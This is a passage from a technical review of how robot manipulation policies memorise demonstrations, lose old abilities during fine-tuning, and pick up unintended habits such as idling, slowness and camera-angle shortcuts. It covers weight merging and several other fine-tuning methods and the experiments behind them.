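Recalling demonstrations is not enough for a task as precise as hanging up a tool. Pan and colleagues tested a nearest-neighbour policy that succeeded in 12% of rollouts at best, with chunks of 16 actions. Its success rate was 4% with chunks of 8, 2% with chunks of 32, and zero with single actions. Flow policies averaged between 58% and 76%, depending on the architecture. Pan and colleagues accept that a lookup table might explain success on simpler tasks, such as moving a can.

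Their test doesn't rule out every kind of lookup. It averaged the actions from the five most similar moments, whereas ALT takes a single match, and it compared exact object positions instead of using ALT's learned encoding. A better lookup might beat 12%. Still, the gap is large, and when a tool has to fit into a tight space, a movement recorded with the tool in a slightly different position is unlikely to work.

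*Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, a retitled 2026 version of the cup study, limits the original claim in another way. It compares three policies on the same data. The diffusion policy memorised, yet performed surprisingly well in unfamiliar scenes. ACT, which predicts action chunks by regression, interpolated between demonstrations but performed poorly in unfamiliar scenes. GR00T, a pretrained generalist policy from Nvidia, interpolated and also performed well in unfamiliar scenes. He, Sznaier Camps and colleagues (2026) describe GR00T's behaviour in those scenes as a mix of interpolation and memorisation in their conference slides.

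So not every policy trained on a small dataset replays it. The 2026 version attributes the difference to GR00T's pretraining, which is plausible, although GR00T also differs from the other two in size and design. For a laboratory that fine-tunes a generalist policy on 50 demonstrations, the GR00T result is probably a better guide than the original experiment.

### From shared patterns to one dataset's details

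A policy can generalise early in training and memorise later. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) trained one diffusion policy on 200 of 1,000 demonstrations of a simulated threading task, and a second on a different 200. They then gave both policies the same new observations and the same starting noise. Early in training, the two policies' actions became more alike, which suggests they were learning patterns common to both datasets. Later, the actions diverged as each policy fitted its own 200 demonstrations.

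The researchers also measured the distance from each policy's actions to the nearest actions in its training set, and divided it by the same distance for an expert's actions in unseen demonstrations. This ratio fell during training, so the policies' actions were moving closer to their training data than an expert's actions in a new demonstration would be.

Early agreement between the policies doesn't mean that they have learned only good behaviour. If the same operator recorded everything and always paused at the same point, both datasets would contain the pause and both policies could learn it early. Stopping before the policy memorises might reduce the quirks of individual recordings, but it probably wouldn't remove a consistent habit. (Sun and colleagues did not test this.)

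Longer training also changes which starting positions the policy can handle. To measure this, Sun and colleagues ran each policy several times from the same start. If $q(c)$ is the chance of success in one rollout from starting condition $c$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ rollouts, averaged over starting conditions, is

$$P_k=\mathbb{E}_c\big[1-(1-q(c))^k\big]$$

They call $P_1$, the ordinary success rate, *reliability*, and $P_k$ for large $k$ *coverage*. A policy that succeeds 50% of the time from one position and 30% from another has a reliability of 40%, and its coverage with ten attempts is about 98%. If more training raises the first success rate to 90% but lowers the second to zero, reliability rises to 45% while coverage drops to about 50%.

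The researchers found that coverage generally peaked before reliability and then fell, both in diffusion policies trained on 200 demonstrations per task and in π0.5, a generalist policy that they trained on 65 simulated tasks. On a real robot pushing a T-shaped block, even with 680 training demonstrations, a version saved after 46 passes through the data beat the version saved after 200 passes by 10% on single attempts and by 20% when each had five attempts.

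### Why validation loss misleads

Validation loss is the training loss calculated on demonstrations held out of training. In most of machine learning, developers stop training when validation loss starts to rise. For diffusion policies this can be much too early. In an experiment by He and colleagues that held out a third of the data, validation loss reached its minimum after about 650 training steps, when the policy could not yet reproduce even its training demonstrations.

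Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared such measures with 930 rollouts on a low-cost arm that had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. He trained four kinds of policy on 12 to 200 demonstrations. For diffusion policies trained on the original recordings, validation loss rose to 3.5 to 5.1 times its value at the first saved version. Over the same period, the error in their actions on unseen demonstrations stayed level or fell, by as much as 29%. The loss can rise while the action error doesn't because the loss averages the network's error in removing noise across all noise levels, while the robot executes only the finished action.

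Action error is a better measure, but it doesn't reliably show which policy will succeed more often. Within each kind of policy, it predicted success no better than the number of training demonstrations did. Across kinds, the diffusion policy with the lowest action error succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts. That comparison is partly unfair, because Cowling scored the diffusion policy over 24 future steps and ACT over 100. But he scored two pretrained policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, over the same 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal (4.98 and 5.11), but SmolVLA succeeded in 38% of rollouts and π0.5 in 73%.

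Pan and colleagues saw a similar mismatch between validation error and success rate in one of their flow policies. Generating each action in three steps instead of one raised the success rate on a tool-hanging task from 6% to 72%, but the validation error barely changed, from 0.093 to 0.092.

Sun and colleagues propose looking at the whole spread of errors instead, by sampling many actions for each unseen observation. The smallest errors show whether the policy can still produce good actions, and the largest show how bad its worst samples are. They then choose the saved version with the best balance between the two. On the threading task, this method picked the same version as a search based on actual rollouts. It still relies on demonstrations, so it can't directly test the policy in situations that no operator reached.

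### Replaying a fault where it makes no sense

Memorisation matters for safety because a policy that replays a movement also repeats its flaws. Suppose that in one of 30 demonstrations the saucer stood near a wall, and the operator scraped the cup along the wall while lowering it. A policy that matches a new scene to this demonstration may make the same sideways movement with no wall there and knock over a glass, although no operator would have moved that way in the new scene.

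In He and colleagues' tests, unfamiliar scenes mostly triggered the same one or two movements. If one of those came from a faulty demonstration, a fault in 3% of the data could also appear in most unfamiliar scenes. He and colleagues did not train on faulty demonstrations, so how often this happens is unknown. Block and colleagues' guarantee gives little protection in unfamiliar scenes, because it assumes accurate learning in the situations the demonstrator reached. A policy that interpolates between demonstrations might not be safer, since a blend of a good movement and a faulty one can still contain part of the fault.

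In Cowling's experiment, a harmless habit in the demonstrations became a serious fault in the trained policies. His recordings began with a short idle period before the operator moved, and the diffusion policies trained on them never left the rest position in 96% of rollouts. They probably got stuck because, as at other pauses, the camera image barely changes while the arm waits. The operator always ended the wait, so the unseen demonstrations contained no example of an arm that stayed put, and the policy's low action error on them did not reveal the fault. Among matched pairs of diffusion policies, cutting the idle period from the training data raised success from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70.

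## How is a pretrained policy fine-tuned on few demonstrations, and what does it lose?

A pretrained policy fine-tuned on a few dozen demonstrations usually learns the new task under the conditions in which they were recorded. However, it often gets worse at other tasks, and it may fail at the new task when the objects, the background or the wording of the instruction changes. Developers can limit these losses by restricting which weights change, by mixing in data from earlier training, or by averaging the weights from before and after fine-tuning. None of these methods distinguishes between the parts of the demonstrations that developers want the policy to learn and the parts they don't.

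### Which weights change

Full fine-tuning, the simplest option, updates every parameter to lower the behaviour-cloning loss on the new demonstrations, and it needs no other data. It can also be quick. Yadav and colleagues needed only 500 updates, each on 32 examples, for their whiteboard-wiping task. But the computer has to store gradients for billions of parameters, and nothing keeps those parameters near their old values.

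Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. For a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the new matrix is

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is small. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096 and $r$ is 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Developers choose it to save memory, or in the hope that a smaller change will do less damage. The drawback is that a low-rank correction may be too limited for a task that differs a lot from the pretraining data.

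Another option is to freeze whole components. Yadav and colleagues tested a version that froze the language backbone and trained only the vision encoder and, where the policy had one, the action module. Nvidia's official recipe for GR00T also freezes the language model, as Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *RARA*. Freezing leaves those weights unchanged, but only the rest of the network can adapt.

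Co-training updates all the weights but mixes pretraining examples into every batch. For the whiteboard task, Yadav and colleagues used 80% new data and 20% old, and training took about 10,000 updates instead of 500. Co-training also requires the pretraining data, which companies may keep private. Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) write in *Actions as Language* that finding a good mixture takes many training runs and robot tests.

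Changing fewer weights does not reliably make a policy more robust. In *PriorVLA*, Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on six tasks from RoboTwin, a simulator for two-armed robots, with 50 demonstrations per task and the same training budget for every method. LoRA did better than full fine-tuning in familiar conditions (78.7% against 66.2%) but worse in varied ones (26.0% against 33.7%). Freezing the vision-language model did worse than both methods in familiar conditions (35.3%) and in varied ones (13.7%).

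### Three tests of a fine-tuned policy

Success in familiar conditions can hide a lot of damage. Yadav and colleagues therefore test a fine-tuned policy in three ways:

- *Familiar conditions*: the new task, with the objects, positions, cameras and backgrounds seen in the demonstrations. In the cup example, this means the same cup and saucer on the same table.
- *Varied conditions*: the new task with changes that the demonstrations did not contain, such as a different saucer or camera angle.
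- *Other tasks*: tasks that the pretrained policy could already do reasonably well, such as closing a drawer.

They first applied this test to full fine-tuning in the Libero simulator. They took a π0 policy trained on 117 Libero tasks and fine-tuned it on about 45 demonstrations of each of three new tasks, such as turning on a stove and putting a moka pot on it.

As training continued, the policy got better at the new task in familiar conditions but worse at other tasks. With too much training, its performance on the new task also began to fall. Every saved version did much worse in varied conditions than in familiar ones, so stopping earlier would not have solved the problem. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to overfitting.

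With a lower learning rate, the policy forgot other tasks more slowly but succeeded less often in varied conditions, possibly because it had not learned enough. A higher rate eventually brought all three measures close to zero.

### Averaging the old and new weights

The remedy that Yadav and colleagues propose, called RETAIN, is very simple. Fine-tune the policy as usual, then take a weighted average of its parameters before and after:

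$$\tilde\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{ft}} = \theta_{\text{pre}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{ft}}-\theta_{\text{pre}})$$

The merged policy is the pretrained policy at $\alpha=0$ and the fine-tuned policy at $\alpha=1$. At $\alpha=0.5$, it keeps half of every change that fine-tuning made to the weights. Merging needs no further training and adds no computation on the robot.

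Merging is not guaranteed to work. A network halfway between two good networks could be useless, just as a robot that averages "left" and "right" hits the post. Yadav and colleagues don't fully understand why merging helps, but they point to earlier findings that networks fine-tuned from the same starting point often lie in one connected region of low error. Training tends to stop near the edge of that region, and averaging may move the weights towards the middle. Merging differs from stopping early because the weights follow a curved path during fine-tuning, so the average doesn't match any version saved along the way.

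The mixing weight $\alpha$ has to be tuned. The researchers prepared three varied scenes for each task, chose $\alpha$ by testing policies in one, and reported results from the other two. On the real robot they tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and 0.5 usually worked best. In simulation the best values were between 0.7 and 0.9, and success fell to almost zero when the merged policy was too close to the pretrained one.

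The real-robot experiments used two tasks. The whiteboard task had 50 demonstrations, which covered five starting positions of the eraser and two orientations, all in one setting. The other task, putting a plate in a dish rack, had 100 demonstrations. The policy had been pretrained on DROID, a collection of about 76,000 real-robot demonstrations in 564 scenes, and on other data. It outputs actions as discrete symbols, so only the Libero experiments tested merging on a flow-matching policy.

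The ordinary fine-tuning methods scored about 70–80% in familiar conditions but only 30–50% on average in varied ones. In varied conditions, merged policies scored close to 80% on the whiteboard task and over 60% on the plate task. They also matched the pretrained policy on 44 trials of other tasks. These scores include partial credit, such as 0.2 for picking up the eraser, and each evaluation of a new task had only ten trials. Small differences between methods therefore mean little, but the gap in varied conditions is large.

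Co-training and then merging gave better results than merging alone on nearly every measure. Yadav and colleagues suggest that co-training helps the policy keep its old tasks, while merging helps it apply what it already knew to the new one. When they taught the same policy the plate task and then the whiteboard task, the combination did better on both than co-training alone, in familiar and varied conditions.

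Merging helped less in Libero, where the starting policy had seen only 5,300 demonstrations. To test whether broader pretraining mattered, the team repeated the plate experiment with three starting policies: one they had pretrained on 20,000 DROID demonstrations, one they had pretrained on all of DROID, and one that had also learned from Physical Intelligence's own data. The more pretraining data a policy had, the more merging improved it in varied conditions.

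They also gave the vision encoder, language backbone and action module separate mixing weights. In a search on one Libero task, the best policies used a mixing weight of 0.8 for the language backbone and the fully fine-tuned parameters for the other two components. On all three Libero tasks, merging only the backbone worked about as well as merging all the components. Most of the damage that merging repairs therefore seems to be in the language backbone, at least in these experiments.

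Merged policies also fail differently. The ordinary fine-tuned policies tended to complete the whole task or none of it. Merged ones often completed part of it and retried after a mistake, presumably because the pretrained policy had learned to recover, though sometimes they kept retrying without success. In one rollout, the arm picked up the eraser and dropped it on the whiteboard instead of wiping the board with it.

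### Later tests of merging

Other groups have since used merging as a baseline for their own methods, with worse results:

| Study | Policy and tasks | Full fine-tuning, familiar / varied | Merged, familiar / varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | π0.5, six RoboTwin tasks | 66.2% / 33.7% | 61.5% / 36.7% |
| Kang and colleagues | Diffusion policy, four RoboTwin tasks | 67.4% / 47.3% | 47.0% / 34.2% |
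| Kang and colleagues | GR00T, five simulated kitchen tasks | 69.2% / 44.3% | 31.1% / 14.8% |

The kitchen result is the most worrying. GR00T had learned from real camera images in DROID and then had to adapt to a simulator. Kang and colleagues suggest that this required a large change in the weights, so the averaged weights fell between two solutions and did not work as either one. If they are right, merging is a poor choice for a laboratory whose robot or cameras differ a lot from those in the pretraining data.

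Two details weaken the comparison as evidence against merging. The diffusion policy had only about 2,000 pretraining demonstrations, so it had little general ability to pass on. Kang and colleagues also tried no mixing weight above 0.75, whereas five of the six merged policies that Yadav and colleagues selected in Libero used 0.8 or 0.9. A higher weight might have preserved more of the performance on the new task.

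RARA, Kang and colleagues' method, lets the weights change. It finds 100 pretraining demonstrations of a similar task, such as removing a pot lid when the new task is opening a blender. It then trains the policy to represent images from the new task like pretraining images from the same stage of the movement. During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the policy's internal representation of the pretraining images close to its pretrained value. Across 13 tasks, RARA's success rate was 9.5 percentage points higher than full fine-tuning's in familiar conditions and 13.6 points higher in varied ones. However, the pretraining demonstrations must show a relevant skill, and with randomly chosen ones RARA did up to 17.1 points worse than full fine-tuning on RoboTwin.

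PriorVLA keeps a frozen copy of the original action module next to the one being trained. The trained module can use the frozen copy's internal activations, but only the trained module's output moves the robot. Running both copies takes extra computation. On the six RoboTwin tasks, this design reached 77.3% in familiar conditions and 48.3% in varied ones. Without the frozen copy, it still scored 42% in varied conditions, compared with 33.7% for full fine-tuning, so over half of the gain over full fine-tuning there came from other parts of the design.

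Guo and colleagues also trained policies on ten Libero tasks and tested them on 30 others without further training. Full fine-tuning, LoRA and merging each succeeded in about 9% of rollouts, and PriorVLA in 19%. Even PriorVLA failed every rollout on 18 of the 30 tasks.

### Protecting the language model

A generalist policy can lose much of its understanding of language and images before anyone fine-tunes it on 50 demonstrations. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) reports that PaliGemma, the vision-language model from which π0.5 was built, correctly answered 53.8% of questions about pictures on a standard benchmark. π0.5 correctly answered 8.2%, even though its training had included language tasks.

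Hancock and colleagues try to prevent this loss by turning the robot's commands into ordinary text, such as "move forward by 4.2 centimeters". The model also writes out the current subtask and a rough plan of motion before each command. Policies that write actions as symbols often use the language model's rarest ones, which have no natural connection to movement. They found that the original language model already assigned a far higher probability to the ordinary text than to the usual action symbols, so it should need to change less to produce it.

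This let them train a 12-billion-parameter model with LoRA alone. It kept over 85% of the original model's performance on questions about images, and it could follow instructions in several languages on a real robot. However, the resulting policy has no diffusion module to generate smooth, continuous actions. The experiments covered only changes of position, not rotation, and a separate language model had to check whether each subtask was finished.

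Aissi and colleagues restore the lost ability after fine-tuning, but plain averaging fails badly here. With a mixing weight of 0.7 or less, a merged version of the policy π0-FAST never succeeded at a Libero task. At 0.9, it succeeded in 5–17% of rollouts, compared with 70–88% before merging.

Their solution is to divide the weight change into components and choose how much of each to keep. For every layer, singular value decomposition writes the difference between the robot policy and the language model as a sum of simple matrices. The merged layer is

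$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_{\text{VLM}}+\sum_k \alpha_k\,\sigma_k\,u_k v_k^\top$$

Here $\theta_{\text{VLM}}$ denotes the language model's weights, $\sigma_k$ is the size of component $k$, the vectors $u_k$ and $v_k$ give its direction, and $\alpha_k$ sets how much of it to keep. A short training run on both captions and robot actions adjusts only the $\alpha_k$. A π0.5 merged this way answered 48.7% of the picture questions and still succeeded in 88–93% of Libero rollouts.

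The method worked because language and action depend on the components differently. Adjusting the 16 largest components in each layer restored most of the language ability, but the robot's success rate stayed at zero until the merged model kept many more components, and it exceeded 90% only when the model kept 1,024. All these robot tests were in simulation.

A policy may answer questions about pictures well but still fail to follow instructions, for example by describing an apple correctly and then reaching for the bread. *APT* (2026) reports a similar gap for π0.5, whose training keeps the action module's error signal from reaching the language backbone. This preserved its ability to follow familiar instructions, but its success on new ones stayed near zero. The paper's remedy is to train the action module on images and movements before connecting it to language. *RAFT* (2026) trains small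 adapters to reason about the task, then freezes them while the rest of the policy learns the actions.

### Do large policies forget less than feared?

The title of one 2026 paper gives an optimistic answer: *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026). The researchers taught policies ten Libero tasks one after another and kept testing the earlier ones. If $c_{k,\tau}$ is the success rate on task $k$ after training on task $\tau$, and there are $K$ tasks, the average loss on task $k$ is

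$$F_k=\frac{1}{K-k}\sum_{\tau=k+1}^{K}\big(c_{k,k}-c_{k,\tau}\big)$$

While teaching each new task, the researchers mixed in stored data from earlier ones. When they kept 20% of the old data, GR00T lost an average of 2.7 percentage points on earlier tasks, and π0 gained 1.6. A diffusion policy trained from scratch lost 12.7 points, and a small transformer lost 24.5. When they kept only 2%, the pretrained policies lost roughly 10–20 points and the small policies lost 40–50.

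Without any old data, however, π0 and GR00T lost between 56 and 76 points on the two groups of tasks tested. Their resistance to forgetting therefore depends on replaying old examples, which a laboratory can't do without access to them. The researchers also replayed the same tasks that they later tested, so their result does not show that a small sample would protect the thousands of other things a generalist policy may have learned in pretraining. Yadav and colleagues did find that co-training almost always helped with other tasks, but not always with the new task in varied conditions.

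A policy can also show little forgetting because it never learned the tasks well. A version of π0 trained from scratch showed no forgetting on average, but its success rate was only 65.5%. Versions that started from a pretrained vision-language model reached 86–90%, with or without robot pretraining.

π0 also relearned forgotten skills quickly. When the researchers retrained it on a task it had lost, it returned to its earlier peak in 6–11% of the original training steps, while the small transformer needed between 33% and 187%. So a pretrained policy that fails at an old task may still retain most of what the task requires. Similarly, a policy may retain most of an unwanted skill that seems to have disappeared after further training.

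The team swapped parts between saved versions of π0 and traced most of the forgetting to the vision-language backbone. This broadly fits the finding that merging only the language backbone is enough, although the swap didn't test the vision and language parts separately.

### Why keeping old abilities does not filter the new data

A fine-tuned policy can retain its knowledge of what an apple is and still fail to apply its new skill when the instruction names an apple. In *Breaking Lock-In*, Huang, Shao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on 80 to 100 demonstrations per task with only one version of the instruction, such as "put bread on plate". They then asked for the apple or the carrot in the same kind of scene. In other tasks they changed "left" to "right" or "upper" to "lower". Policies fine-tuned in the ordinary way tended to repeat the trained movement regardless of the instruction.

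Merging did not solve this problem. Merged policies succeeded in 24 of 40 trials in which only the position of the objects changed, but in 12 of 140 trials with new instructions. A policy could therefore do fairly well on all three of Yadav and colleagues' tests and still ignore a simple change of wording.

Huang and colleagues got much better results, 106 of 140, with a method that has two parts. During training, a penalty keeps the vision encoder's weights near their old values. On the robot, the policy predicts a direction of movement for the new instruction, $v^+$, and one for the trained instruction, $v^-$, and combines them:

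$$v=v^-+w\,(v^+-v^-)$$

A value of $w$ above 1 exaggerates the difference between the two instructions, which steers the policy away from its trained behaviour. The penalty alone was enough for most new object names, but the policy never succeeded on the four tasks with new locations until the researchers added the second part. That part works because developers know what the trained instruction was. They could not use it in the same way against an unnoticed pause, because the pause was not part of any instruction.

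The merging formula has the same limitation because it multiplies the whole change in the weights by $\alpha$, including whatever the policy learned about the saucer, the napkin behind it and the operator's pause. *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime* (2026) uses this kind of scaling on LoRA adapters that teach a robot a desired style of movement. Lowering the scale preserves more of the policy's old ability but removes more of the new style. It would probably also weaken an unwanted style, along with the skill that developers wanted.

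Merging may still weaken some shortcuts, since a policy that works against new backgrounds can't rely entirely on the old background. A copied habit is harder to remove, because copying the operator's pause lowers the loss under full fine-tuning, LoRA, freezing and co-training. A policy that pauses and then puts the cup down correctly would also pass all three tests.

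## Which unintended behaviours does a policy pick up from demonstrations?

Policies copy operators' pauses, slow pace and choice of strategy. They also learn shortcuts that no operator demonstrated, such as choosing the task from the camera angle instead of the instruction. Both can cause severe failures. Some policies stop permanently where the operator only hesitated, and one fine-tuned generalist policy went from 30 successes in 30 trials to none when researchers lowered the table by 8 cm.

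### How a pause becomes a permanent stop

Operators often pause just before a difficult movement, such as grasping a glass. *Exploiting Policy Idling for Dexterous Manipulation* (Chen, Brakel and colleagues, 2025) studied how such pauses affect the trained policy. It counted a robot as idling when its joints barely moved for a set time. On nine simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, with 214 to 616 human demonstrations each, the paper's main policy idled in 84.9% of its failed rollouts. A diffusion policy, tested on only some of the tasks, idled in 22.3% of its failures.

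A simplified example shows why the two might differ. The main policy is trained by regression that minimises the average absolute error, which pushes its predictions towards the median of the demonstrated actions. Suppose the operator waits for 40 steps (0.8 seconds at 50 commands a second) and the camera image stays the same throughout. For each of the next 20 actions, the demonstrated action is "stay still" in more than half of the training examples with that image, so the median is to stay still. The robot stays still for 20 steps, receives the same image and predicts the same 20 actions, so it never moves again.

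A diffusion policy samples one of the demonstrated continuations instead. An ideal policy that executes 10 steps at a time has a one in four chance of sampling a chunk in which the movement begins during those steps, so it should start moving after a few attempts. In practice, most of Cowling's diffusion policies never left their rest position. Chen and colleagues found that the variance of the main policy's actions in idle states was about a sixth of what it was elsewhere, so the policy was repeating one small action rather than switching between different ones.

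The team tried to reduce idling by removing the smallest movements from the data and having the robot execute 40 steps per chunk instead of 20. Idling fell from 84.9% of failures to 3.5%, but overall success often fell too, even after they tried several movement thresholds. They suggest that small movements often belong to the hardest part of a task. An operator lining up a peg with a hole moves very little, so a filter based on movement size can delete careful alignment along with the pauses. Longer chunks also make the robot slower to react. Cowling had much better results from cutting idle time, but he cut it from the start of his recordings, where the arm had no precise work to do.

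A policy can idle even if its demonstrations contain no pauses. Chen and colleagues trained a policy to insert a connector with a robot hand, using a million simulated runs by another policy that did not pause. On the real robot, the trained policy still idled in 90% of its failures, probably because the real scene differed from the simulated one. Developers therefore have to check the demonstrations before concluding that a policy idles because an operator hesitated.

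The idling was at least partly responsible for the failures. When a program detected idling and raised the real arm 5 cm before letting the policy continue, the success rate rose by 15 to 35 percentage points, although each test had only 20 trials.

### Slow operators and mixed strategies

Policies also inherit the speed of their demonstrations. In *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a robot's slowness comes from its demonstrations. They recorded 412 demonstrations of stacking three cups and fine-tuned π0.5 on them. The policy succeeded in 29 of 30 trials and took 6.02 seconds on average.

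They then kept the path of each demonstration but changed its timing. Let $s$ be the distance along the path, and let $\hat v(s)$ be the speed at which a second model expects a fast demonstrator to move at that point. The new time at which the arm reaches $s$ is

$$\hat t(s)=\int_0^s \frac{ds'}{\hat v(s')}$$

A pause adds no distance, so it takes no time on the new clock. The policy fine-tuned on the retimed data again succeeded in 29 of 30 trials but took only 4.40 seconds. It also learned to predict faster speeds, and at one of these speed settings it took 3.50 seconds without losing reliability. At least 40% of the original policy's time was therefore unnecessary.

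Training only on the fastest demonstrations did not work. When Moon and colleagues used just the shortest quarter of the recordings, the policy succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, and its successful rollouts took longer than before, at 7.14 seconds. The harm from having less data probably outweighed the benefit of the faster pace, since slow demonstrations can still contain useful information about where to move.

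Some slowness is also necessary. Oh, Domae and Yagi (2026), in *EgoSpeedUp*, trained a flow-based policy on 80 demonstrations of each of two tasks. One was to straighten a rope, which is easier with a quick swing, and the other was to move a small tower of blocks without toppling it. They compared the original timing with a uniform speed-up and with the pace at which people did each phase of the task by hand:

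| Timing of the training data | Rope: successes, average time | Blocks: successes, average time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 of 20, 14.8 s | 11 of 20, 14.5 s |
| Four times faster throughout | 11 of 20, 5.9 s | 5 of 20, 4.9 s |
| Human pace in each phase | 16 of 20, 5.6 s | 17 of 20, 12.9 s |

The rope operators had been much slower than the task required. With the blocks, the human pace was only slightly faster than the original, and speeding everything up fourfold caused more failures. Developers therefore can't treat all slowness as a bad habit. With only 20 trials per result, the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

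When several people record the demonstrations, they may use different strategies, some worse than others. If 20 of 50 operators slide the cup across the table instead of lifting it, a diffusion policy that matches the distribution of the demonstrations exactly will slide the cup in about 40% of rollouts.

A policy might also mix the strategies within one rollout. Suppose it chooses between sliding and lifting independently for each of five chunks. The chance that it makes the same choice every time is $0.4^5+0.6^5$, or about 9%. In practice, the first chunk usually changes what the camera shows, which makes it easier for the policy to continue with the same strategy. But the current image may not show some aspects of the strategy, such as its speed.

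Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, tested whether a longer history of observations helps. Their tasks included three from RoboMimic, a simulated benchmark with demonstrations by several people. Ordinary diffusion policies did worse with 16 past observations than with only the latest ones. Policies with a long history that were also trained to reconstruct their past actions outperformed policies without a long history by more than 30% on average across six tasks. Two of these tasks were designed to require memory, so not all of the gain comes from following one operator's strategy. A policy that follows one strategy throughout may also still perform badly because the strategy is poor.

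### What counts as a shortcut?

Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, give a formal definition of a shortcut. They divide everything that determines an observation $x$ into task-relevant factors $u$, such as the saucer's position and the instruction, and task-irrelevant factors $v$, such as the camera angle or the napkin. The right action $y$ depends only on the relevant factors:

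$$p(y\mid x)=p(y\mid u)$$

A policy $\pi_\theta$ has learned a shortcut if its actions also depend on $v$:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\neq \pi_\theta(y\mid u)$$

By this definition, an operator's habitual pause above the saucer is not a shortcut, because the operator pauses there regardless of where the napkin is. The pause is part of the demonstrated distribution $p(y\mid u)$, so a policy without shortcuts can still copy it. Varying the scene can therefore reveal shortcuts but may miss copied habits.

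Shortcuts become possible when $u$ and $v$ are statistically dependent in the training data:

$$p_{\text{train}}(u,v)\neq p_{\text{train}}(u)\,p_{\text{train}}(v)$$

A policy usually learns unintended associations from demonstrations by accident. In one of the datasets that Xing and colleagues examined, people moved about in the background while the operators did the tasks, so the background changed together with the task. Someone could also tamper with demonstrations to make a policy learn a harmful association.

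Large datasets can have the same problem, because they often combine recordings from many laboratories, each with its own tasks, robots and cameras. Xing and colleagues tested three generalist policies trained on the Open X-Embodiment collection. In a simulator, they told the policies to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one part of the collection. All three consistently went to pick up a Coke can, a task that appears only in another part. The researchers attribute this to the policies relying more on visual cues than on the instruction.

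### How much can a camera angle reveal?

Xing and colleagues calculated how strongly an irrelevant factor can predict a relevant one when a dataset consists of two separate parts. Suppose two laboratories contribute equal numbers of demonstrations. Laboratory 1 records cup positions $u_1$ from camera angles $v_1$, and laboratory 2 records positions $u_2$ from angles $v_2$. The laboratories share no positions or angles, and position and angle are independent within each laboratory.

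Entropy, written $H$, measures how many bits of information one needs on average to identify a value. To identify a position in the combined data, one first needs one bit to say which laboratory it came from. One then needs the average number of bits for a position within a laboratory:

$$H(u)=1+\frac{H(u_1)+H(u_2)}{2}$$

The same formula holds for the camera angles $v$. Seeing the angle reveals the laboratory, which gives one bit of information about the position. It reveals nothing more, because the two are independent within each laboratory. The mutual information $I(u;v)$ is therefore exactly one bit. Dividing it by the average of the two entropies gives a score between 0 and 1:

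$$\bar I=\frac{2\,I(u;v)}{H(u)+H(v)}=\frac{2}{2+D/2}=\frac{4}{D+4}$$

Here $D=H(u_1)+H(u_2)+H(v_1)+H(v_2)$ is the total diversity within the two laboratories, in bits. With one position and one angle per laboratory, $D=0$ and the score is 1, so the angle determines the position completely. With eight equally common positions and eight equally common angles per laboratory, each entropy is 3 bits, so $D=12$ and the score is $4/16=0.25$.

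More diversity makes the shortcut less sufficient on its own but does not remove it. Even in the second case, the mutual information is still one bit, because the camera angle shows with certainty which laboratory's eight positions are possible, though not which of the eight is right. If each laboratory had only one instruction but eight positions, the policy could still choose the instruction from the angle.

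Overlap between the laboratories can remove the correlation between position and angle, for example if both record the same positions from the same angles. Xing and colleagues give a formula for the correlation score's upper limit, which falls to zero when the laboratories share all the values. However, their proof works only if the shared values are equally common in both laboratories. Suppose both use the same two positions and two angles, but laboratory 1 uses the first of each in 90% of its demonstrations and laboratory 2 in only 10%. The formula gives a limit of zero, but the true score is about 0.32. A few shared examples may therefore leave much of the correlation in place.

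The datasets in real collections overlap very little. In a widely used selection of 27 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, only 165 of about 182,000 instructions appear in more than one dataset. Most of these datasets contain fewer than ten tasks.

The score measures what a policy could learn from the irrelevant factor, and other things determine whether it does. Xing and colleagues offer a partial explanation based on a linear model that starts with all its weights at zero. With squared error, the initial gradient for the weight on $v$ is

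$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial w_v}=-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(y,v)$$

If the gap between the two laboratories' values of $v$ doubles, the covariance and the gradient double too. A model may therefore learn a large visual difference before a small one in wording. In Open X-Embodiment, the datasets differ more in their images than in their instructions, which fits the coke can result. A large network isn't a linear model, so this is only a plausible mechanism.

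### Policies that follow the camera

To test the theory, Xing and colleagues used ten Libero tasks in which a robot puts a bowl on a plate. The bowl starts in a different position in each task, and the instruction changes to match. They built training data from two sets of demonstrations, each with its own bowl positions and range of camera angles, and then tested the policies with the pairings swapped. A policy has learned a shortcut if it reaches for the bowl position that was paired with the camera angle in training.

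The experiments covered a diffusion policy and a small generalist policy called MiniVLA, both trained from scratch, and π0, fine-tuned with LoRA. All three could become completely dependent on the camera angle and fail every test with swapped camera angles. Widening the range of angles within each set of demonstrations reduced this dependence, as did narrowing the gap between the two ranges. The policies usually stopped relying on the camera angle before they started to succeed, so a failed rollout doesn't necessarily indicate a shortcut.

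Adding bowl positions helped the generalist policies but not the diffusion policy, which received no instructions. Xing and colleagues think the diffusion policy had no good way to tell from images alone which parts of the scene mattered.

More variety can also make the problem worse. When the researchers increased the number of camera angles from two to ten by giving every task its own angle, MiniVLA's success in the swapped tests fell to zero. According to the theory, this happens because the score rises from about 0.46 when ten equally common tasks are divided between two fixed angles to 1 when each task has its own. Developers therefore need to vary the camera angle independently of the task.

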